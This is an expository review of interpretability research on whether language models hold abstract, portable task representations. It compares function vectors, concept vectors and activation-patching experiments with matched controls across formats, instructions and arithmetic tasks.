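In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model forms the same representation of a task from instructions as from examples. They extracted function vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", and these vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the vectors came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors extracted from examples. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, instructions and examples shared seven in two versions of Llama 3.2 3B and four in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompts do not produce a common task representation, at least as measured by function vectors. A vector can therefore work when transplanted into another context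 without being the model's only representation of the task.

The strength of the original case also depends on which contexts the three studies crossed:

| Difference between donor and recipient | Merullo and colleagues | Hendel and colleagues | Todd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Template | Yes, to strings of random words | No, arrows in both | Yes, to 20 other templates and ordinary sentences |
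| Number of examples | One to none | Several to none | Ten to none |
| Competing task in the recipient | Only the repetition of a pattern | Yes, for three pairs of tasks | Only weakly, in the sentence asking for a synonym |
| Answer format, such as multiple choice | No | No | No |
| Language of the prompt | No | No | No |
| Modality | No | No | No |

Two of the studies included translation as a task to transfer, but none moved a vector from prompts in one language to prompts in another. The evidence for invariance is therefore good for content words and for the presence of examples, and moderate for templates. The main baseline was a run without a transplant, whereas Quirke also asks for transplants that keep the answer or the computation fixed. The untested format changes matter especially because Opiełka and colleagues later found that function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B cluster more by prompt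 format than by concept.

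## The case that transplanted vectors remain tied to their format

Opiełka and colleagues found that the function vector for a task such as antonyms differs depending on whether the donor prompts are English word lists, French word lists or multiple-choice questions, which suggests that it does not capture the task in the abstract. Vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Transplanted vectors often carried over the donor's language or layout along with the task.

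An earlier paper by the same team defines the standard that the vectors fail to meet. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, call a network's encoding $f$ of a concept invariant if

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

where $x$ is any prompt that expresses the concept, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of changes that preserve its meaning, such as a change of language or format. No real network will satisfy this exactly. In practice, researchers check whether two activations are more alike when their prompts share a concept or when they share a format.

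### How concept vectors differ from function vectors

The 2026 study covers seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, translation, plurals, the past tense, categories (apple → fruit) and effects of a cause (rain → wet). Each appears in three formats: open-ended lists in English, open-ended lists in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The multiple-choice prompts offer four lettered options, and the three wrong ones are answers to other items in the same dataset. Each combination of concept and format has 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The team ran them through two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

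To build function vectors, they ranked attention heads by their causal effect on scrambled prompts, as Todd and colleagues had done, but averaged the effect over all three formats instead of using English lists alone. Averaging over formats had made little difference in the 2025 paper, where adding French and multiple-choice antonym prompts left 89% of the top 100 heads unchanged, though it might be expected to favor heads that work in any format.

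For concept vectors, they ranked the heads by representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from cognitive neuroscience. It has three steps for each head:

1. Record the head's output $v_i$ at the last token of every prompt $i$, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, $S_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \lVert v_j \rVert}$. This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
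2. Build a design matrix $D$, in which $D_{ij}$ is 1 if prompts $i$ and $j$ share a concept and 0 if they do not, whatever their formats.
3. Compute the correlation between the two over all pairs:

$$\text{Concept-RSA} = \rho\big(\{S_{ij}\}_{i>j},\ \{D_{ij}\}_{i>j}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. An invented example with four prompts and two heads shows how it works:

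| Pair of prompts | $D_{ij}$ | Similarity in head A | Similarity in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym list, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Plural list, plural multiple choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Antonym list, plural list | 0 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Antonym list, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Plural list, antonym multiple choice | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

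In head A, the two pairs that share a concept are the most similar, and the correlation is 0.83. This is the highest value possible for these six pairs because the design matrix has so many ties. In head B, the pairs that share a format are the most similar, and the correlation is 0.

A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the few heads with the highest RSA scores. It differs from a function vector only in the choice of heads. In the transplants, the best number of heads was between one and five, depending on the model. Since the RSA score does not depend on the model's answer, a head can score highly without affecting the output.

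### Similarity within and across formats

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered seven different concepts. Function vectors for the same concept had a similarity close to 0 when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. Language made less difference, since vectors from open-ended prompts in two languages still clustered by concept in the 2025 paper. The vectors therefore differ mainly by question type, and changing the question type is a larger change than the rewording used in most other tests, such as the eight templates per task in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026).

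Concept vectors, unlike function vectors, clustered by concept across formats. They still depended partly on format, since vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.55. In all four models, concept vectors encoded more about the concept and less about the type of question than function vectors did.

The function vectors might separate by format simply because a multiple-choice prompt calls for a letter and a word list calls for a word. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues removed the letters from the multiple-choice prompts given to Llama 3.1 70B, so that the model had to answer with one of the listed words. The function vectors still clustered by format. The team also examined three heads that ranked in the top ten for each of the three formats separately, where an abstract core would most likely be. The outputs of these heads clustered by concept within multiple-choice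 prompts, but outputs for the same concept were again nearly orthogonal between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. The team concludes that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format".

The two methods also picked different heads:

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared among top 5 | Shared among top 20 | Shared among top 100 | Expected by chance among top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
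| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The last column gives the average overlap of two random sets of 100 heads, which is $100^2$ divided by the number of heads. The leading heads of the two kinds are almost entirely different, although both kinds occur in similar layers. But the overlap among the top 100 is about three to seven times the chance level, so the two properties are related.

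The 2025 paper reports that concept vectors also have limits. For the concepts "previous" and "next", the team found no invariant vectors. The vectors grouped instead by the kind of list, such as weekdays or the alphabet, or by whether the items were words or letters. Even for antonyms and categories, the vectors in Llama 3.1 70B clustered by format when the prompt had one example and became more invariant from the second example on. The vectors could also encode the right concept when the model's answer was wrong, which suggests that the model can detect a relation without using it.

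### One antonym vector from three formats

Opiełka and colleagues tested the vectors in a new context by adding them to the ambiguous prompts described earlier, which give three examples of one relation and then two of translation into French. The table shows the tokens that antonym vectors boosted most, in percentage points, in Llama 3.1 70B for the query "salty". Without a vector, the model favored the French translation.

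| Donor prompts | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English lists | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French lists | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" presumably begin *sucré* and *doux*, two French words for "sweet", so the French function vector transferred the right relation but in the wrong language. The multiple-choice vector mostly transferred the layout. Answers in the donor prompts look like "(d)", and the five tokens that gained most in the recipient were brackets, spacing and the letter A. The concept vector favored "sweet" in all three cases.

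This example is a single query, at a layer chosen for its strong effect with English donors, but averages over 100 prompts per concept show a similar tendency. Function vectors usually gave the larger gains when donor and recipient had the same format, but often lost much of their effect when the formats differed, especially with multiple-choice donors. There were exceptions for particular concepts and models. Concept vectors gave smaller but steadier gains.

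The shift toward French appeared in the two larger models and was negligible in the smaller ones. The vectors seem to carry a general signal for translation or for a foreign language rather than French vocabulary, since function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much.

A further test on Llama 3.1 70B used recipient prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. For the query *vivo* ("alive"), the right answer was now *muerto* ("dead"). Concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model toward Spanish antonyms rather than English ones. The vectors therefore strengthened the antonym relation, while the language came from the recipient prompt. Both kinds of vectors had weaker effects here than in the main experiment.

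The team also measured consistency separately from success. They compared the model's next-token probabilities after adding a vector from the matching format, $q$, with those after adding one from another format, $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. It was lower for concept vectors in every model, and the gap was wider for multiple-choice donors than for French ones. But this measure favors weak vectors, since two vectors that barely change the output also leave nearly identical distributions. The "salty" example is better evidence because all three concept vectors had large effects there.

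### Why causal effect and invariance can come apart

An experiment on cross-format patching shows that these results don't simply mean that function-vector heads serve one format at a time. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers averaged each head's output over intact prompts in one format and inserted the average into scrambled prompts in another. They checked whether the five heads with the largest effects were among the standard function-vector or concept-vector heads.

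| Donor format | Recipient format | Largest average effect of a single head | Function-vector heads in the top 5 | Concept-vector heads in the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English list | French list | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| French list | English list | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English list | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French list | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English list | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
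| French list | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Transplanting one head's output from multiple-choice prompts into an English list could raise the probability of the correct answer by 23 percentage points, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. These heads therefore have a causal role beyond the format their activations came from. But concept-vector heads, whose outputs look the most abstract, never appeared among the top five. The evidence is thin for multiple-choice recipients, where no head raised the probability of the correct answer by more than 2 percentage points.

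Both findings can hold at once. Suppose that a later component responds to the dot product of its input with $w = (1, 1)$. The vectors $(1, 0)$ from a word list and $(0, 1)$ from a multiple-choice prompt are orthogonal, but both produce a response of 1. Now suppose that another head outputs $(1, -1)$ for every antonym prompt, regardless of format. Its output is invariant but has an effect of 0 on this component. RSA measures how similar a head's outputs are, and patching measures how much the rest of the network responds to them, so a high score on one does not imply a high score on the other.

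Patching in single heads from multiple-choice prompts can restore answers in a word list, while transplanting the whole multiple-choice function vector yields an opening bracket. A plausible but untested explanation is that this results from differences between the two interventions. Patching replaces one head's output at its normal strength, and the recipient's layout already indicates what kind of answer to give. The transplant adds the sum of several heads, which the team multiplied by ten in this model, so it also amplifies any trace of format.

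Concept vectors, the more abstract of the two kinds, also had minimal effects in zero-shot prompts, which supplied much of the original evidence for abstract task representations. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can introduce a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. The ambiguous prompts include three examples of the target relation, which give a concept vector something to strengthen.

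Opiełka and colleagues conclude on a conference poster that abstract representations exist in language models but do not drive in-context learning. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. The patching experiments replaced one head at a time, so they could miss a contribution spread over many heads. The team also acknowledges that it may have overlooked heads that specialize in one concept, because it looked for heads that encode all seven at once.

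They offer two hypotheses about how the two sets of heads relate:

- **Detection and execution.** Concept-vector heads identify the relation, and function-vector heads turn it into an answer in the required format. This fits the cases where the concept vector was right and the answer wrong. But patching a head captures all its effects on later layers, including any that pass through function-vector heads, so heads that detect the relation should have shown some effect. They might have escaped notice if many of them share the work.
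- **Parallel or backup circuits.** The two sets work independently, and concept-vector heads matter only when something else fails, or not at all. Their absence from the patching results supports this, as does the fact that both sets sit in similar layers, which leaves little room for one to feed the other. It is harder to explain why the model responds to concept vectors in ambiguous prompts if it normally makes no use of them.

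The study does not directly test either hypothesis. One possible test would be to disable the concept-vector heads and see whether the outputs of the function-vector heads change.

### Function vectors from instructions

Multiple-choice questions change the form of the answer, but Davidson and colleagues kept the answer the same and specified the task with written instructions instead of examples. They had Llama 3.1 405B write instructions for 50 datasets after seeing examples of each task, then kept the five instructions per task that worked best for each model under study.

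The usual way of finding function-vector heads relies on shuffled labels, and an instruction has no labels to shuffle. The researchers needed another kind of prompt that was similar to the original but said nothing about the task, and they tried three:

- **Random tokens.** A sequence of the same length in which each token is about as probable, according to the model, as the corresponding token in the instruction. The result is gibberish.
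- **Real text.** A fragment of Wikipedia with about the same length and overall probability.
- **Other instructions.** An instruction for a different task, again matched for length and probability.

The third baseline, an instruction for another task, controls for more than the other two. It still indicates that there is a task to perform, so a head that restores the right answer must supply information about which task it is. With the other two, a head might score well partly because it signals that there is a task at all. The three baselines selected broadly similar heads, although the third's selection differed somewhat, and the researchers averaged over the baselines.

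The resulting vectors recovered only part of the benefit of instructions. They raised the best models' zero-shot accuracy above 50%, but the study's two main post-trained models scored 83% and 85% with the instructions in the prompt. The vectors also did poorly on prompts with shuffled examples, where vectors derived from examples work well.

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples are mostly distinct, but they share four to seven heads, while two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. Instructions also seem to rely on more heads, since the average effect of the top 20 was two to five times as large for examples as for instructions in the four main models.

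#### Swapping the heads

Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and taking the activations from the other. All the mixed vectors did worse than the regular ones. Heads chosen with instructions mostly worked better with activations from examples than the reverse, and the causal effects of single heads show a similar asymmetry. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points:

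| Heads chosen with | Effect in prompts with examples | Effect in prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The researchers compare 0.37 with 0.19 and infer that the heads used for instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads used for examples contribute less to following instructions. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the difference, because the typical head in the network has a larger effect with instructions.

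The comparison changes when each effect is measured against that of the best heads for the same kind of prompt. The instruction heads achieve 25% of the best heads' effect in prompts with examples (0.37 of 1.47), and the example heads achieve 28% in prompts with instructions (0.19 of 0.67). In the other three main models, the figures are 16–23% and 33–50%, which reverses the asymmetry. The accuracy results still favor the researchers' interpretation, but activations from examples may simply be a stronger source whichever heads they come from.

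#### Adding two vectors

If the two kinds of vectors hold different information, adding both should help more than adding one. It did in three of the four main models. But adding two vectors is also a larger intervention, so the researchers ran a control that added the same vector twice. In some models, this worked about as well as adding both. The doubled vector matched the combination less often in other settings, such as when the researchers tested vectors from one kind of prompt on the other. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from different information and some from strength alone, but the study does not separate the two.

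#### From post-trained models to base models

Instruction vectors worked better in post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and suit users' preferences. The researchers transplanted vectors from these models into the corresponding base models, which lack that training. In Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B, accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the same vectors in the post-trained versions. In the Llama 3.2 models, the transplants had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

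Where the transfer worked, the base model could already carry out the task once it received the vector, but it could not reliably produce such a vector from an instruction. Post-training may therefore mainly improve how the model turns an instruction into a task representation, and leave the later steps mostly unchanged.

Davidson and colleagues found no task representation common to instructions and examples, but they point out that their methods could have missed one.

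### Could the vectors still share an abstract core?

Defenders of abstract task representations can accept most of these results. Two mechanisms that overlap only partly may still share a component, and the near-orthogonality of function vectors is weaker evidence against a shared component than it appears.

Suppose that each function vector has length 1 and is the sum of a format part $a$ and a concept part $c$, which are orthogonal to each other, and that the parts for different formats are unrelated, as are those for different concepts. Two vectors with the same format and different concepts then have a cosine similarity of $\lVert a \rVert^2$. Opiełka and colleagues measured about 0.90 within a type of question, which leaves about 0.10 for $\lVert c \rVert^2$. Two vectors with the same concept and different formats would therefore have a similarity of about 0.10 even if their concept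 parts were identical. We would expect them to be nearly orthogonal whether or not the concept part carries over between formats. A better test would subtract each format's average vector before comparing them.

A small core would also be consistent with the bracket that followed "salty", because a vector made up mostly of format should mostly transfer format. The core could still be an abstract representation, but the function vector as a whole would not be one.

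There is some evidence that a small part of an activation can do most of the work. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied 34 factual relations, such as country and capital, in Llama 3 8B. At layer 30, they estimated the directions in the residual stream that vary most with the target output. In one representative run, there were 73 of these out of 4,096. They then patched only that part of the activation from a prompt with intact examples into one with shuffled examples:

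$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

where $P$ keeps only the chosen directions. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 60.5%, compared with 66.0% for the intact prompt, a recovery of 78.8%. Patching the other 4,023 directions left it at 40.0%. Donor and recipient had the same format, however, so this experiment shows that the task information is compact without showing that it is invariant. Layer 30 is also close to the output in a 32-layer model, and the directions may partly encode the answers.

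Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reply more directly in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. Their coauthors include Eric Todd and David Bau, who worked on the original function vectors, and Ellie Pavlick, who worked on the capital-city experiment. They looked for attention heads whose output, converted into token scores, describes the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, one head in layer 16 promotes words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. It does this whether the prompt gives instructions or examples.

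On average, 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instruction prompts and example prompts. The researchers then averaged the heads' activations over prompts of one kind, scaled them up and patched them into zero-shot prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. Activations from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, had a much smaller effect. Depending on the task, the patches recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance.

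These heads are largely different from the function-vector heads, so the result is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' finding. But it is evidence against a general split between abstract representations and causal ones, because the lexical task heads work across different kinds of prompts and also affect answers in zero-shot prompts, where concept vectors had little effect.

The criterion for these heads is loose, since a head qualifies if at least one of its ten top tokens is on a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts, though the researchers report how the number of heads changes with stricter thresholds. The method also finds only tasks that can be described in a few words, and Yang and colleagues call the mechanism partial. Their main comparison, between instructions and examples that call for the same kind of answer, does not include multiple choice, the format in which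 function vectors differed most.

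## The case for distrusting transplants without matched controls

A transplant may change a model's answer because the inserted activation carried over the donor's task, because it carried over the donor's answer or wording, or because it was a large enough change to disturb the model. Quirke argues that researchers cannot tell these explanations apart without matched controls, which are comparison transplants that keep one of these factors fixed. In Quirke's experiments, several attention heads passed the usual tests of importance to a task, but none of those tested with matched controls carried the task cleanly into another prompt.

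### Four kinds of evidence

Papers that assign a role to a component often combine several findings, which Quirke separates into four:

1. Removing the component damages the behavior (necessity).
2. A simple classifier can predict the task from the component's activation (decodability).
3. After the removal, putting the component's own activation back into the same prompt repairs the damage (ablation reversal).
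4. Moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the donor's computation there (cross-prompt transfer).

The first three do not imply the fourth. For example, a head might only track which numbers are in the prompt. Removing it would impair addition and restoring it would repair the damage, but moving its output to another prompt would transfer the numbers, not the addition.

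Quirke tested this in three models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The prompts came from five families: arithmetic, comparisons (such as picking the largest of four numbers), digit properties (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. Each family had 25 prompts in a fixed template and included opposed computations, such as addition and subtraction. A sixth family, factual recall, served only as a reference point.

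To find important heads, Quirke set the output of each head to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. With $\Delta_f(h)$ as the fall for family $f$ when head $h$ is off, the head's selectivity for a target family is

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

A high score means the head matters much more for one family than for any other. In 13 of the 18 model-family combinations, the top five heads formed a cleanly selective set.

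Classifiers could also identify a prompt's family from the outputs of the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. The classifiers' accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected heads have a special role.

The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five computation families, although every model and family appears at least once. Donor and recipient shared a template, a set of candidate answers and an answer format, but differed in the computation required. These experiments therefore test the heads in an override setting, not across a change of format.

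### Addition and subtraction of clock times

The clock-time prompts given to Qwen ask what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Switching off the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop in any other prompt family was 0.486. The highest-ranked head was needed mainly while the model processed the question. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% at the answer positions.

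Quirke then moved this head's activations from addition prompts into matched subtraction prompts. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. Reported alone, this result would look like evidence that the head carries addition.

The same-computation control used donors that asked for the same operation as the recipient, so there was no new operation to transfer. It raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.338, or about 3.8 times in probability. Subtracting the control leaves

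$$1.209 - 1.338 = -0.129$$

so nothing remains that one could attribute to addition. Answers that neither operation would produce also became more likely. Moving all five heads gave the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 against 1.600 for the control. Quirke concludes that the patch moved the general context of the donor prompt.

The figures have no confidence intervals, so they do not establish that the control had the larger effect. They don't need to, since a claim about addition requires the main transplant to have a larger effect than the control. A fairer complaint is that the chosen head was always more likely to carry information about words than an abstract operation, because it is in the model's first layer, where its only input is the vectors of the tokens themselves.

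### What each control rules out

| Control | What stays the same | What a comparable effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | The requested operation, while the context or wording changes | The patch carries general features of the donor prompt |
| Same answer | The answer, while the operation changes | The patch carries the answer or something tied to it |
| Same prompt | Everything, because the recipient receives its own activation | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
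| Size-matched random | The size of the change, in a random direction | Any change of this size would have a similar effect |

Experiments on arithmetic show why the same-answer control matters. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for calculations that a Llama 3 model got right in one format, such as a word problem or a line of Python code, but got wrong as a plain equation. They copied the activations of selected MLP neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues infer that the formats share one arithmetic circuit, which is in the wrong state when the model fails.

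But each donor contained the same sum as its recipient and therefore had the same answer. Neurons that carried "35" would repair 17 + 18 just as well as neurons that carried out the addition. Two of the study's other findings make this a serious possibility. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier could first read the answer reliably at layer 19, and the patch covered layers 16 and up. Among the shared neurons for addition, the most common types responded to features of the result rather than features of the numbers being added. A donor such as 40 − 5 would help separate the two explanations. If it repaired 17 + 18 equally well, the neurons would be supplying the answer.

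Random vectors can also have surprisingly large effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to steer the events in generated stories by adding a vector to the model's activations. At two of the six steering strengths, a random vector shifted the outcome under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The intended vector still outperformed the random one by about 18 to 34 points, but a comparison with no steering would have misstated its effect.

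#### Why the top answer has to change

Quirke's rule that a transplant must change the ranking of the answers guards against reading too much into small shifts. A rise in log-probability may mean only that an unlikely answer has become slightly less unlikely. For example, one set of directions in a Qwen head carried information about order across numbers, letters and dates. Adding the corresponding vector at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222. The effect grew with strength, as one would expect from a real mechanism, but even the largest rise multiplied the probability by only 1.25. On ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, the highest strength changed no answers, and same-answer controls could move the scores about as much.

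This criterion will miss some weak effects. Quirke accepts that the directions bias the model slightly and denies only that they switch it to another computation.

A new top answer after a transplant can still be ambiguous. If the donor prompt asks for the largest of four numbers and the recipient prompt asks for the smallest of the same four, copying the donor's answer would give the same output as applying the donor's task to the recipient's numbers.

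*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) avoids this by using prompts where the answer shows which of three ways the model used the transplant. In the recipient's text, Bill is in the hospital and Jeff is in the room with the football. In the donor's text, it is Bill who has the football, and he is in the kitchen. The model has to say where the football is. It will answer "room" if it ignores the transplanted message and "kitchen" if it copies the donor's answer. It will answer "hospital" only if it takes "Bill" from the message and looks up his location in the recipient's text.

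He and Wu checked the three-answer test on small networks built either to forward an answer or to combine two pieces of information, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. They also trained two models that differed only in their training data. Both models answered almost perfectly, failed when the channel between their modules was cut, and followed the donor under an ordinary patch. But the three-answer test showed that one copied the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the information in all 512. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a similar transplant raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

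### Results for the other heads

Eight of the transplants that Quirke presents as representative used heads or sets of heads that the model needed while processing the prompt. These heads were the best candidates for carrying a task, according to the first three tests.

| Model and task | Heads moved | Damage repaired within the prompt | Change in log-probability of donor's answer | Further result |
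|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Top-ranked | 0.82 | +1.209 | Same-computation control: +1.338 |
| Llama, digit properties | Third-ranked | 1.00 | +0.001 | Top answer changed in 0.9% of prompts |
| Llama, comparison | Second-ranked | 0.95 | −0.210 | No change in top answers |
| Llama, comparison | Third-ranked | 1.04 | −0.015 | No change in top answers |
| Mistral, dates | Top-ranked | 1.02 | +0.001 | No change in top answers |
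| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 | No change in top answers |
| Mistral, comparison | Top-ranked | 0.95 | +0.126 | Lead over correct answer: +0.236, against +0.279 in the control |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 0.83 | +0.088 | Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 64.5%, against 72.5% to 60.0% in the same-answer control |

None of these transplants redirected the model to the donor's computation more than a control did. The three cases with a positive effect of any size, in Qwen's clock times and Mistral's comparisons, are the most informative because a researcher without controls could have reported each one as a successful transfer.

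The other five had almost no effect or pushed the model away from the donor's answer. These results are evidence against a portable task representation only if the procedure could have detected one.

### Positive controls

To check this, Quirke ran positive controls, which apply the procedure to a representation already known to work. One control used the function vector described earlier, which worked when the prompt left the comparison task open. This method of adding and scoring a vector can therefore detect a task representation in a write setting.

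The same vector failed in the override setting, even though it demonstrably carries a task. All the head transplants also competed with a task in the recipient, so a head's failure is poor evidence that the head carries no task.

The other positive control was a toy transformer with two layers and four heads, which Quirke trained to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. Three copies, each trained from a different random start, learned the task perfectly. In one, the residual stream at the token that names the operation held a compact representation of it, and swapping the state there switched the operation in 97% of cases. In this copy, adding a vector for the opposite operation raised the override rate from 0.04 to 0.94, while the strongest size-matched random vector reached 0.33. The other two copies did not form a strong representation of the operation,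 so they had nothing suitable to transplant.

The procedure can therefore override a competing task in at least one small network. But this result is for a residual-stream vector, whereas Quirke's main tests moved attention-head outputs in much larger models.

### An operation inside a longer calculation

A model might represent an operation only when it has to combine several steps. Quirke tested this in Qwen with expressions of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. In an invented example, the model would answer 15 for (7 − 2) × 3, and a vector that replaced subtraction with addition should change the answer to 27.

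The vector was the average difference between residual-stream states for the two inner operations, at the layer where a classifier separated them best. Quirke decided in advance that the test would be valid only if the model solved enough of the problems unaided and the dose noticeably changed its output without making answers wrong when the operation stayed the same.

The model gave the answer for the inserted operation in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. With no successes in $n$ trials, the upper end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the success rate $p$ at which such a run of failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

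$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109$$

So the true success rate for this vector is probably below 11%, well under the 30% that Quirke specified as the effect of interest. Expressions of the form $(a \pm b) + c$ gave the same result.

This null result is better supported than those for the heads, because it has an explicit bound and checks on the dose. But for the expressions with multiplication, the vector strongly affected the output in only one of the two directions. Quirke also had no positive control at the same layer, and an attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed its checks before the test began. A different vector or layer might have worked.

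### Could a weak instrument explain the null results?

Defenders of portable task representations can reply that Quirke moved too little of the model's state, or moved it to the wrong place. Quirke largely accepts this and does not claim that such representations are absent. Quirke tested selected attention heads with fixed templates and left out MLPs and larger groups of components.

One reason to take the reply seriously is that a component's effect can depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence as an interaction:

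$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{component}} - Y_{\text{rest}} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

Each $Y$ is the model's score when the component, the rest of the network, both or neither process the donor's input. Suppose the score is 0 with neither, 0.1 with the component alone, 0.2 with the rest alone and 1 with both. The interaction is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. Transplanting the component alone would show an effect of 0.1, although the component contributes 0.8 when the rest of the network is in the donor's state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that have near-zero effects in isolation but matter when certain other heads are active. They did not study Quirke's heads, but those heads also had to act on their own while the rest of the network processed the recipient's input.

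The number of token positions replaced can make a similar difference. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one task and tried to make it perform another. Replacing the state at one position, either the last token of the examples or the first token of the query, never worked at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the states of all the example tokens at layer 8 worked in 48 of 50 trials for the best pair of tasks. Vectors from random sources and size-matched noise had no effect.

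However, the average over all 56 pairs of tasks was only 16.7%, and for the best pair, inserting the activations in shuffled positions still achieved 55%. Replacing the activations at every example token in an early layer also comes close to replacing the examples themselves. The failure at single positions is narrower than the title suggests, because Hendel and colleagues overrode a competing task from a single position, the final token before the answer, which Cheng and Zhang did not test.

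The best evidence for the reply comes from arithmetic word problems. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced the entire residual-stream state at the last token in Llama-3 8B. In their main example, the donor problem amounts to 5 + 3 and the recipient to 11 − 7. The model would answer 8 if it copied the donor's answer, 4 if it ignored the transplant, and 18 if it applied the donor's operation to the recipient's numbers. The log-probability of 18 peaked with transplants at layers 13 and 14. From layer 15 on, the transplant also brought in the donor's numbers, and the model moved toward 8.

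The same researchers then used donors with letters in place of numbers, such as a story that calls for $x - y$. These donors have no numerical answer to carry over, yet the transplants still made the model favor 2 over 8 when the recipient called for 5 + 3. The transplants also worked with unrelated stories and with multiplication and division. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave similar results.

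Cheng, Cao and colleagues do not describe a size-matched random control, but there is no particular reason to expect a general disturbance to favor 18 or 2. Their experiment shows that a model of the size Quirke studied can hold an arithmetic operation in a form that works in another prompt, even against a competing operation. This is compatible with Quirke's results for individual heads, because a whole residual-stream state combines the outputs of many components. The experiment does make it plausible that the null results in arithmetic came from a weak method.

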